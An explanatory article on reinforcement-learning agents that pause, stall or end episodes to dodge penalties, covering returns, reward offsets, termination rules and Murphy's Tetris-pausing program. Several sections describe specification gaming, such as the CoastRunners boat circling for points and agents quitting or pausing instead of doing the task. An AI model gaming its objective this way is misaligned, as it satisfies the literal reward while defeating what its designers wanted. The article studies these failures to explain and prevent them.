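# Agents that pause, stall or end their own episodes to avoid bad outcomes

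## Rewards, episodes and endings

Some automated agents avoid a bad result by pausing, stalling or ending their task before it happens. A program that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo games paused Tetris when it was about to lose. Irpan (2018) relays a colleague's account of an agent that was learning to navigate a room and walked out of bounds, which ended the episode and the penalties. Chen, Li and colleagues report in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) that a humanoid robot's walking policy, trained from scratch, stopped in front of obstacles and so avoided falling. The same comparison underlies all three cases, and explaining it requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a higher numerical score.

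### Agents, rewards and returns

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives some description of the environment's current state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and finds itself in a new state. A robot's motors and sensors count as part of the environment, even though they are part of its body. So does whatever computes the reward, because the agent must not be able to change its own task at will.

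A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to each action available in each state, and training adjusts those probabilities. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run of the task, usually with later rewards discounted:

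G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, n is the number of steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Take a robot in a maze that loses 1 point on each of its first three steps and gains 10 points for getting out on the fourth. With γ = 0.9 its return is

G = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58

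Working backwards is often easier, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. The return is 10 from the last step, −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 from the step before it, −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 from the one before that, and −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58 from the first.

A discount factor of 0 makes an agent entirely short-sighted, and a factor near 1 gives distant rewards almost full weight. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In one of the textbook's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and the robot shows no improvement. The return is 1 whether the escape takes four steps or four thousand, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. Designers commonly fix this by adding a small penalty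 on every step, as in the worked example, and many of the later cases where agents quit involve that penalty.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, where "expected" means averaged over everything left to chance. Value is defined only relative to a policy, so the maze entrance has a value of 4.58 for a robot that takes a direct route and a much lower value for one that wanders.

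### How an episode ends

An episode is one run of a task from a starting state until it ends, such as one game, one trip through a maze or one attempt at a question. It ends in a terminal state, after which no reward counts. Sutton and Barto treat the terminal state as one that leads only back to itself and always yields zero reward, so the same formula for the return works whether or not a task ever finishes. The value of a terminal state is therefore always zero. Ending an episode is better than continuing only if continuing would bring a negative total reward.

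Many episodes end only because they reach the experimenter's time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), by Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, describes a widely used library of test environments that distinguishes this kind of ending, called truncation, from termination. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, such as a win or a crash. Truncation depends only on the number of steps, and the task could have continued. The learning algorithm should value the future at zero after a termination, but after a truncation it should use an estimate of what the final state was still worth. Learning programs that mishandle the value after termination can acquire a bias toward ending or prolonging episodes, as the diagnostic tests in *DERAIL* (2020) show.

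The distinction between a termination and a cutoff affects behavior well before the episode ends. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line is a termination, the best policy may cross it at a speed and angle that would put the car into the wall a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is only a cutoff, the best policy drives as though the race continued, so it takes the last lap more slowly and safely.

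### Carrying on or taking a way out

Every case of pausing, quitting or stalling depends on whether continuing the task has a higher expected return than some available way out. If the way out has the higher return, an agent that maximizes return will take it.

Suppose the maze has a side door at the entrance that ends the episode with a reward of 0. If the robot needs n steps to reach the proper exit, and gets −1 for each step except the last, which gives +10, its return is −10 + 20 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. That is 4.58 for four steps, 0.63 for seven and −0.43 for eight. The robot should therefore go on if it can reach the exit within seven steps, and leave by the side door if it needs eight or more. Irpan describes a similar setup built by a colleague, though he notes that the story is second-hand. Penalties were plentiful in the room, positive reward was too hard to reach, and walking out of bounds ended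 the episode without a penalty. Adding the same constant to every reward can also change whether leaving early is the better choice, even though it doesn't change how good and bad steps rank against each other.

An agent can avoid a bad outcome by pausing the episode or by ending it. The Tetris program paused the game, which froze its state, so it never lost. Pausing is possible only if the agent's actions include a pause button or something equivalent. An agent can end the episode by dying, crashing, leaving or declaring itself finished, and it then receives the reward for that ending and nothing afterward. A language model that replies "I don't know" also ends its episode, with a score fixed in advance.

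The agent can also stay in the episode without acting and collect the reward for standing still at each step. Suppose that reward is −0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Standing still forever then has a return of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so it is better than any attempt to move with an expected return below −1.

Designers sometimes foresee, before training begins, that an agent could avoid penalties by stalling. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a policy meant to reach a target value with as few simulator calls as possible. The reward is −1 for each call and 0 otherwise, so a policy that never called the simulator would earn the maximum return of zero without reaching the target. To prevent this, the designers added a penalty for any episode that ends without reaching the target, large enough that every failure scores below every success. If the budget is L calls and the policy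 has made l of them when time runs out, the penalty is −(L − l) − 1. With a budget of ten calls, a policy that makes three and then idles gets −3 − 7 − 1 = −11, while a success that uses all ten calls gets −10. A failed episode totals −11 however many calls the policy made, so idling gains it nothing.

Researchers often describe these behaviors in human terms. Irpan calls the policy that left the room "suicidal". *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses "death" and "suicide" as technical terms for mathematically idealized agents, and shows that such agents seek or avoid death depending on the sign of their rewards. In *The Irrational Machine* (2025), "paralysis" is one of several robot "neuroses". It is defined mechanically, as a set window of time in which the number of planning cycles passes a threshold while the robot makes no moves and expected progress is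 negligible. One cause given is that the robot's calculations rate doing nothing as slightly better than acting under uncertainty. "Suicide" and "giving up" likewise describe what an agent does, and don't imply a wish to die, discouragement or any other feeling.

### Specification gaming

Pausing or stopping to avoid a bad outcome can be the right choice. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and can search for them, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. Searching on a low battery risks draining it, and the robot loses 3 points if it has to be rescued. Suppose each can earns one point, a search finds two cans on average, waiting brings one, and the battery survives a search seven times in ten. The next reward then averages 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 for searching and 1 for waiting. Judged by the next reward alone, the robot should wait, and its owner would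 presumably agree.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward, this is also called reward hacking. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a better-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but its scores were on average 20 percent higher than those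 of human players.

The boat collected more reward than it would have by finishing. An agent that pauses or leaves usually collects no further reward, but it avoids further penalties. The definition covers both cases. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. On that reading, it also includes the rules for what ends an episode and what penalty follows. The lack of a penalty for walking out of bounds in the navigation task was therefore part of the specification, as were the rewards inside the room. Krakovna and colleagues also attribute such behavior to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and expect better algorithms to find loopholes that weaker ones miss.

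### Optimal policies and policies that got stuck

That diagnosis holds only if pausing, stalling or ending the episode scores best under the reward as written. Often it does not, and the agent has stopped learning too soon. Watching the agent is not enough to tell which has happened.

The clearest demonstration is a classroom exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026). An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and is meant to reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. The goal gives a reward of +10, each ordinary step gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Two pits also end the episode, normally with a reward of −10, and the nearest is four steps from the start. When Jueng changed the pit reward to +5 and trained ten agents from different random seeds, all ten learned to head for a pit.

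The grid is small enough to calculate the optimal policy exactly, and that policy goes to the goal. Eight steps to the goal return 10 × 0.95⁷ less about 0.60 in step penalties, or 6.38. Four steps to the pit return 5 × 0.95³ less about 0.29, or roughly 4.0. The agents' choice of the pit looks like reward hacking, and Jueng admits to having first read it that way, but they had learned the route with the lower return. The pit was closer to the start, and falling into it ended the episode before they could discover the goal, so the goal's higher value seldom propagated back to the states they visited.

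Jueng then raised the pit reward to +20. All ten agents again went to the pit, but this time it was the better route by exact calculation, with a return of 16.86. The two routes are worth the same at a pit reward of 7.774, and above that the pit is better.

More training will not help at +20, because the agent has already found the best policy for a bad reward. Someone has to change the reward or the rule that ends the episode. At +5, the written reward already favors the goal, but the agent hasn't explored enough. It needs to try more actions other than those it currently rates highest, or perhaps to start some episodes nearer the goal.

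In general, an agent early in training is bad at its task and expects little from continuing, so it may do better by taking a way out, even where an expert would do better to continue. In the maze with the side door, a robot that still needs thirty steps to find the exit can expect a return of about −9. It learns to leave through the side door, and then gets little of the practice that would have taught it to reach the exit in four steps. Irpan thought in 2018 that such poor local optima, policies better than similar ones but far from the best, were much more common than true reward hacking.

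Larger tasks seldom allow an exact calculation. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each time step on which it had not fallen. A bonus of 1 worked best. At 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, and when the bonus was too small, it tended to fall forward. They call both failures local minima, their term for the same kind of trap. This seems right for the walker that only balanced, since walking without falling would earn the same bonus plus the reward for forward motion.

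In one experiment, Reda and colleagues trained a walker with a policy that set target angles for the joints instead of raw torques. This made it easy to learn a fixed standing pose, which earned the survival bonus. They addressed this without changing the reward, by first training the walker from a wider range of starting poses and then moving it to the ordinary start once it had a basic gait.

When a fix changes the reward, its success is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues countered their robot's halting with a bonus for forward speed. Such a bonus can make moving earn more reward than standing still, but it can also help a learner reach a gait that the old reward already favored, so its success does not show which fault the robot had. A more informative check is to score another policy, even a hand-written one, under the original reward. If that policy scores higher than standing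 still, the robot was stuck in a suboptimal behavior. If it doesn't, the question remains open, because an untried policy might score higher.

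## The program that paused Tetris before losing

An agent can find a way out of a losing game without learning by trial and error. The program that paused Tetris tried button presses in a simulated console and kept the ones that made certain numbers in the console's memory go up. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) explains how the program worked and what it did in seven games. Murphy wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a conference known for joke papers, but assured readers that the work was "100% real".

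The system's first program, learnfun, infers what counts as progress from a short recording of a person playing. The second, playfun, then searches for button presses that produce more progress. Neither contains rules or strategy for any particular game. Murphy says in *Learnfun and Playfun*, his summary for a 2013 talk, that the approach works on dozens of games without modification.

### How learnfun infers what winning is

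The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Games usually keep each important fact in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and a third the current level. Learnfun reads only this memory, not the picture or the sound. It is based on the assumption that winning always means some value going up.

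A single byte is often not enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., level 1-4 is followed by 2-1, so the level byte drops from 4 to 1 when the player finishes a world. Murphy solved this with lexicographic ordering, the rule that dictionaries use to order words. Applied to pairs of world and level bytes, it ranks them by world first and uses the level only if the worlds are equal. ⟨2, 1⟩ therefore ranks above ⟨1, 4⟩, and ⟨1, 2⟩ ranks above ⟨1, 1⟩. The same rule handles numbers too large for one byte, so a two-byte counter that goes from ⟨3, 255⟩ to ⟨4, 0⟩ counts as increasing.

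An ordering can use any list of memory locations. It compares two snapshots of memory at the first location on the list where they differ, and ranks the one with the larger byte higher. Learnfun accepts a list only if no snapshot in the part of the recording it is analyzing ranks below the previous one. It starts with an empty list and adds locations chosen at random from those that preserve this property. Each new location must also break at least one tie left by the earlier ones, which excludes bytes that never change.

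A single ordering might capture only a byte that rose once, and even useful values sometimes fall, as Mario's horizontal position does when he backs away from an obstacle. Murphy therefore had learnfun produce many orderings: 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from snapshots spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 frames apart. A frame is one refresh of the screen, or about a sixtieth of a second. Each ordering gets a weight based on where its first and last values rank among all those it took during the recording. An ordering that climbs from its lowest value to its highest gets a weight near 1, and one that ends below where it started gets 0. The weighted orderings are the objectives that playfun tries to increase.

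This method cannot distinguish a value that rises because the player is doing well from one that rises because time is passing, so a counter that goes up by one every frame gets a high weight. The method also cannot detect any goal that involves lowering a number. In The Karate Kid, the player wins by reducing the opponent's health, and Murphy attributes the program's poor result there partly to its inability to track a byte that decreases.

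Learnfun also cuts the recorded player's button presses into chunks of ten frames, about a sixth of a second each, which Murphy calls motifs. It weights each motif by how often it occurs. In Mario, the common motifs consist of holding down the right button. The motifs for Tetris and Bubble Bobble include a press of the start button, which pauses the game during play, because both games open with menus that require it.

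### How playfun searches

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. The emulator can save the exact state of a game and return to it, and the same button presses from the same state always have the same result. Playfun can therefore try a sequence of presses, look at the memory afterward, return to the saved state and try another.

Murphy's early versions chose whichever motif gave the best immediate result. This often left Mario too close to an enemy to jump clear. Dying also changed little in memory at first, because the game took some time to put Mario back at a checkpoint. Murphy then had the program judge each state by the worst of several random continuations, each a few seconds long. Mario now jumped over enemies, but he hesitated in front of medium-sized pits. A program that considers only danger can do well by waiting at the start of the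 level until time runs out, so Murphy added the best continuation to the calculation.

The version that played Tetris replaced both measures with a single procedure:

1. Keep 40 candidate futures. Each is a sequence of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly 0.8 to 13 seconds, built at first from random motifs.
2. Take the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
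3. Play each possible move in the emulator, then play every future from the state it leads to, and compare the memory at the end with the memory at the beginning.
4. Commit to the move with the best "optimistic" score, which is based only on the futures where the objectives went up.
5. Drop the five worst futures, replace seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best, lengthen any that have become too short, and start again.

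With 40 moves and 40 futures, playfun may simulate 1,600 continuations to choose the next sixth of a second of play. On a high-end desktop computer, it took about an hour to play 16 seconds of the game.

The optimistic score makes sense because playfun can still choose what to do after the next move. If a move leaves several good continuations open, it doesn't matter that others end badly, so a defeat in one simulated future subtracts nothing from the move's score. But if nearly every continuation ends in defeat, the move has few gains to add to its score, and another move will probably score higher.

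### What happened in Tetris

Playfun was very bad at Tetris. It spent several seconds going back and forth between the title screen and the menu before starting a game. It then stacked the pieces in a way that Murphy calls "worse than random" and cleared no lines. As the screen filled up, it briefly played a little more sensibly. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed start, which paused the game, and never unpaused it. Murphy commented that "the only winning move is not to play", a line from the 1983 film *WarGames*.

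Murphy suggests that the program stacked pieces hastily because placing one earns a few points, which probably looked like progress. The game's code suggests a slightly different reason. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, a detailed analysis of that code, shows that a piece adds no line score unless it completes a line. The player can still earn a few points by holding the down button to make a piece fall faster. The game also counts the pieces that have appeared, and Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*, a wiki page on the game's memory, lists a separate count for each of the seven shapes. If learnfun picked up any of these counts, dropping pieces quickly would have looked like progress even when the score stayed the same.

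The benefits of careful stacking probably came too late for the search to find. At the slowest speed, a piece moves down one row every 48 frames, according to the speed table in Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/ROM map*. A piece that falls the full height of the board at that speed takes more than 900 frames to land, which is longer than the longest future the search tried. Holding the down button shortens the fall, but the search's limit of 13 seconds is still only enough time for a few pieces.

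For the same reason, the search could not detect a loss until the stack was high. With only three rows left to fall, a piece lands in under 200 frames even at the slowest speed, so the search can reach the end of the game. This fits Murphy's guess that the late period of better play began when some of the simulated futures included the end of the game.

### Why pausing scored better than losing

The explanation for the Tetris pause has to be pieced together from separate remarks by Murphy. He says that start was among the motifs for Tetris, so the program could pause, and that some of the objectives learned for Tetris appear to be frame counters, which rose smoothly through the whole recording. His explanation of why a pause scores well comes from his account of Bubble Bobble. Paused states there "probably look like modest progress", because values such as the music cursor, which tracks the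 position in the background music, keep advancing.

Applying that explanation to Tetris is an inference, but the game's code supports it. At every screen refresh, a routine interrupts the game and adds one to a two-byte frame counter. The routine runs on the menus and the opening legal notice as well as during play, so the counter very likely keeps rising during a pause.

However, it should also continue to rise after a game over, so it cannot by itself explain why pausing beat losing. Some other objective must have gone down, or stopped going up, when the game ended. Judging from the code, one possible cause is the "curtain" that the game draws over the board after a defeat, one row every four frames. The curtain's value in memory is 79, which is lower than the value of an empty square (239) or a filled one (123 to 125), so any objective that depends on those bytes could fall within a couple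 of seconds. If the program then pressed start in a simulated future and began a new game, the score would presumably go back to zero as well.

A simplified calculation shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose that playfun had three equally weighted objectives, and that it scored a future by adding 1 for each objective that rose and subtracting 1 for each that fell:

| Objective | Playing on with room to spare | Pausing | Losing |
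|---|---|---|---|
| Frame counter | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Score | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Byte for a filled square | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Pausing scores lower than ordinary play but higher than losing. A program with these objectives would play on while it had room and pause only when it would otherwise lose, as playfun did. The table illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct the actual scores, because playfun used more objectives than these and Murphy does not list their memory locations for Tetris.

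Staying paused also scored better than resuming in every later comparison. Resuming led back to the futures that ended in defeat, while the next piece stayed still for as long as the game was paused. Playfun's objectives didn't penalize waiting, and each passing frame even counted as progress because of the frame counters.

This makes the pause a plausible case of specification gaming, since it satisfied the inferred objectives but defeated the purpose of playing. The poor stacking before it was a different kind of failure, caused by a search that didn't look far enough ahead. The code analysis also describes a program built specifically for Tetris that plays past level 30. Such play raises the score and the number of pieces as well as the frame counter, so it would probably have done far better than a pause under Murphy's objectives too. Pausing became Playfun's best remaining move only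 after its stacking had left it in a hopeless position.

### Pauses and wasted lives in Bubble Bobble

In Bubble Bobble, pausing helped the program play better. The player controls a small dinosaur that traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. On its last life, with monsters closing in, playfun paused the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. It then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. It reached level 5, though Murphy's recording had stopped at the start of level 4. Murphy ended the run at level 5, partly because the program was pausing so often.

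Playfun keeps searching while a pause freezes the monsters. Every ten frames it drops some of its worst futures and generates new button presses, so a thousand frames of pausing gives it about a hundred more rounds to find an escape from the same position. Murphy thought the pauses showed that all the current futures were bad and that the program needed to search different ones.

More searching could not have saved the Tetris game if the stack was already blocking the place where the next piece appears. The game ends when a new piece has no room, and no sequence of buttons can make room at that point. The program therefore never stopped waiting for a better future in Tetris, although it stopped after 17 seconds in the other game.

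The program was much less careful with its spare lives. It wasted them early in the Bubble Bobble run, and Murphy noticed the same thing in other games where the player reappears soon after dying. In the search, death worked as a fast way to get to the corner where the dinosaur starts. After finishing World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., Mario also jumped straight into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy thought this happened because going back one screen was a small loss, the objectives did not include lives, and the other futures were probably making little progress. Learning agents have also died on purpose in Atari games when they lost little by dying.

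The program did not always pause when it ran out of good futures. In Pac-Man, it got so far from the remaining dots that none of its futures reached them, and it ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left on the first level. Murphy doesn't mention any pausing in that game or say whether the motifs for it included the start button.

### When "press no buttons" took over

During development, Murphy sometimes saw waiting take over the entire search even when the game was not paused. Playfun raises the weight of a motif when using it seems to have led to progress, and doing nothing usually improved some objectives because of the frame counters and the music cursor. The "press no buttons" motif therefore gained weight and appeared in more futures, and the futures that contained it tended to survive, until every future consisted of waiting.

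The feedback can be fast. Murphy set the factor for adjusting weights at 0.8, so if playfun divides by that factor to raise a weight, ten increases in a row multiply the weight by about nine.

Murphy added two guards against this. He limited how large or small a motif's weight could become, and he had playfun choose some futures at random. In the version he reports, five of the 40 futures were random and the other 35 followed the weights. The guards kept some activity in the search but did not change the objectives that made waiting look good. Murphy used the same settings for every game, so the guards were presumably active when the program paused Tetris. They may have had little effect by then, because most buttons other than start are likely to do nothing in a paused game, so even a varied set of motifs can amount to waiting.

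Changing the objectives helped more in another case of stalling. In World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., Mario would jump onto a ledge to collect four coins, then jump against the wall of the dead end until time ran out. The frame counter and the music cursor were again part of the reason, along with a bug in the game that let the screen scroll slightly without Mario advancing. Murphy spent about six weekends on problems in this level. He added a backtracking step that reconsidered several hundred frames of past play, but it did not get Mario off the ledge.

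While writing the paper, Murphy found a mistake in how learnfun weighted its objectives. The code treated each one as if it had started from zero, so an objective that began high and then fell could still get a large weight. After he fixed it, Mario collected the coins, jumped down almost immediately and finished the level. Murphy concluded that the objectives needed more work than the search did.

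Patashu, a reader of the paper, suggested in the 2013 forum discussion *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher* that the program could gradually reduce the weight of any value that rises whatever happens, such as the frame counter. In the simplified Tetris calculation, removing that counter lowers the score for a pause from 1 to 0 and for a defeat from 0 to −1. A pause would then add nothing to a move's optimistic score, which counts only gains, although playfun would still throw out the losing futures first. Patashu also saw a problem with the idea, which is that some of these counters might stop while the player's character is dying. Those counters would help to tell good play from bad, but a human recording with few deaths might never show this.

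Another option was to remove the start button. Murphy found the start presses annoying but was uneasy about blacklisting the button, and he pointed to its use in Bubble Bobble for getting rid of bad futures. He suggested letting playfun skip a turn instead, which would give it another round of searching without adding frames to the game. Skipping turns could replace the useful pauses in Bubble Bobble, but it would not obviously have prevented the pause in Tetris, because start would still be available and the frame counter would still make a pause look like progress.

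Blacklisting the start button would have prevented the pause, but it would also have left playfun unable to get through the menus. The released code has an option that avoids this problem by copying the opening frames from the human's recording. If the human pressed start only in those frames, the motifs would not need to include it. The program would then have lost at Tetris, since removing the button would not improve how it stacks the pieces.

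### How the story has been retold

Popular accounts often say the program learned or decided to pause. A 2013 headline on the games site Kotaku said the program teaches itself to play. A *Tetris* article on the humor site Cracked says the AI "concluded" that its best move was to pause and give up, and that the program had great success in *Super Mario Bros.* "with no guidance".

The program had a good deal of guidance. A recording of a person playing supplied both its objectives and the button presses it started from, and Murphy developed and tuned the system on Super Mario Bros. before trying the other games. Even in Super Mario Bros., it got only as far as World 1-3.

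Playfun paused after comparing simulated futures, as it had done every ten frames since the game began. This was not reinforcement learning either, because playfun had no policy that improved over many episodes and did not learn from repeated games of Tetris that pausing prevented a loss. It lost only in simulation, and each time it returned to the saved state and continued from there. The weights of the motifs did change during a game, which is a limited form of learning, but they recorded which button presses had recently gone with progress, not past defeats.

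Playfun was about to lose because it had filled the board without clearing a single line. Cracked also suggests that the AI had picked up on the mathematical fact that, if Tetris chooses its pieces at random, it will eventually produce a run of zigzag pieces long enough to defeat any player. That fact had no part in this game, and Playfun could look no more than 13 seconds ahead.

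## Why a constant added to every reward changes the best behavior

Murphy's frame counters credited every frame equally, whatever was happening in the game. Designers of reinforcement learning tasks often deliberately add a similar constant to the reward at every step, as a penalty or a survival bonus. This constant is a reward offset. If the agent's choices affect how long the episode lasts, they also affect how many times it receives the constant, so adding the constant can change which policy is best.

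### How the offset enters the return

Call the constant c, and suppose an episode lasts T steps. The offset adds

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return, or simply cT without discounting. The amount depends on the length of the episode and on nothing else the agent does.

If every policy produces episodes of the same length T, adding c to every reward changes every return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking also doesn't change in a task that never ends and has a discount factor γ below 1, because γᵀ shrinks toward zero as T grows and every policy gains c/(1 − γ). If the policy affects T, a negative c favors policies that end the episode early, and a positive c favors policies that keep it going.

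Two exercises in Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* cover the two cases. The first uses a task that never ends, in which an agent moves around a grid, gaining 10 or 5 points for leaving certain squares and losing 1 for bumping into the edge. The reader must decide whether the signs of these rewards matter or only the differences between them, and the answer is only the differences. With the book's discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every square by 10, so the best policy stays the same even though no reward is negative any longer.

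The next exercise covers adding a constant in an episodic task such as running a maze, where the signs of the rewards do matter. If a robot gets −1 on every step until it escapes, its best policy is to take the shortest way out. Adding 1 makes every reward zero, so a robot that never escapes does as well as one that leaves at once. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Reward Centering* to warn about shifting rewards in episodic tasks. Adding 2 instead makes every step a gain of 1, so the best policy is to avoid the exit, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

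### A goal, a pit and a penalty

Suppose a robot starts 20 steps from a goal worth +10 and 2 steps from a pit worth −1. Reaching either one ends the episode, each step costs p points, and there is no discounting. Going to the goal returns 10 − 20p, and going to the pit returns −1 − 2p. The pit is better when

−1 − 2p > 10 − 20p

which means that 18p > 11, or p > 11/18, about 0.61. The goal is worth 11 points more but is 18 steps farther away, so the order reverses when 18 steps cost more than 11 points.

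That calculation assumes a robot that knows the way. Consider a beginner that reaches the goal in 20 steps on 30% of its attempts and otherwise wanders for 100 steps until the episode stops. Its expected return from trying is

0.3 × (10 − 20p) + 0.7 × (−100p) = 3 − 76p

Falling into the pit still returns −1 − 2p, because it takes no skill. It is now the better choice when 74p > 4, or p > 4/74, about 0.054.

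| Penalty per step | Going to the pit | Going to the goal, skilled robot | Trying for the goal, beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.05 | −1.1 | 9 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | −1.2 | 8 | −4.6 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 | −35 |
| 0.7 | −2.4 | −4 | −50.2 |

A penalty between 0.054 and 0.61 leaves the goal as the better choice for the skilled robot but makes quitting better for the beginner. A designer who checked a penalty of 0.1 against only the best policy would find no problem, because the goal scores more than 9 points higher than the pit. But at that penalty, a beginner would have to succeed on about 49% of its attempts before trying was worth more than the pit. Much like the agents in Jueng's grid, a beginner that learns to head for the pit gets little of the practice that would raise its success rate.

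The threshold also depends on how long a failed attempt lasts. If the episode stopped after 50 steps of wandering instead of 100, the beginner's threshold would rise to 4/39, or about 0.10, provided the learner counted no rewards or penalties after the cutoff. Discounting with γ = 0.9 lowers the skilled robot's threshold from 0.61 to 0.33, because the goal's 10 points are worth only 1.35 at the start, while the early penalties keep most of their value.

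A survival bonus creates the opposite problem. If each step adds b points instead of subtracting p, a skilled robot earns 10 + 20b by going to the goal and 100b by avoiding both the goal and the pit until time runs out. Avoiding the goal earns more when b exceeds 0.125. Without a time limit, any positive bonus would make avoiding the goal the better choice.

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) shows that offsets can have large effects in practice. With a standard learning method, a simulated double pendulum reached an average return of 5,500.9 when an offset made all its rewards positive, and 35.6 when one made them all negative.

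### When the task continues after a restart

The penalty stops affecting which behavior is best if reaching the goal or the pit puts the robot back at the start and the rewards keep counting. The natural measure is then the average reward per step. Repeated trips to the goal earn 10 points every 20 steps, or 0.5 − p per step. Repeated falls into the pit lose 1 point every 2 steps, or −0.5 − p per step. The beginner averages 3 points and 76 steps per attempt, or about 0.04 − p per step. The penalty lowers all three averages equally, so even the beginner does better to keep trying for the goal than to fall into the pit, however large p is.

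In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) built tasks of this kind from standard simulated robots and Atari games. When a walking robot was about to fall, for example, it lost 10 points and restarted, but the rewards after the restart still counted. Policies trained in these tasks scored higher in them than policies the same algorithms learned in the ordinary episodic versions. They scored higher because they earned more reward between restarts, even though they restarted more often.

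Removing the episode's ending therefore stops a constant from changing the ranking of behaviors, but it does not make the agent avoid falls. How often the agent falls depends on the penalty for restarting. When Wan and colleagues raised that penalty, agents restarted less often, and in some cases the overall reward improved.

An offset can still disrupt learning in a task that never ends. Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent managed a queue, choosing whether to accept jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on their priority. The researchers made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. All five had the same best policy, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently on each.

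The difficulty comes from how much the constant adds to the values. With γ = 0.99, an offset of 8 adds 800 to the value of every action. The learner has to estimate that 800 along with the much smaller differences that determine which action is better, and errors in estimating the 800 can hide those differences. Naik and colleagues addressed this with reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. Q-learning then performed similarly on all five versions. Wan and colleagues also found that offsets had little effect when they added centering to several algorithms that use neural networks.

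Centering subtracts the average reward from every reward, so it is itself a constant offset and doesn't fix agents that quit early in episodic tasks. If the agent loses 1 point at every step, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero, which leaves the agent no reason to finish.

### Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

Instead of adding a constant to every reward, a designer can guide an inexperienced agent more selectively, for example with a small reward for moving closer to the goal. Adding rewards like this to speed up learning is called reward shaping. Like a constant, these rewards can change the best behavior, and an agent may collect them and neglect the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

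The method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The potential might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the new state's potential on arrival and gives it back when it leaves. Over an episode of N steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the total extra return is

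γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in that state. The 2026 paper *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* includes a short version of this proof.

The cancellation also prevents an agent from profiting by going in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop may still carry positive shaping rewards. Their discounted sum is still the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves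 it.

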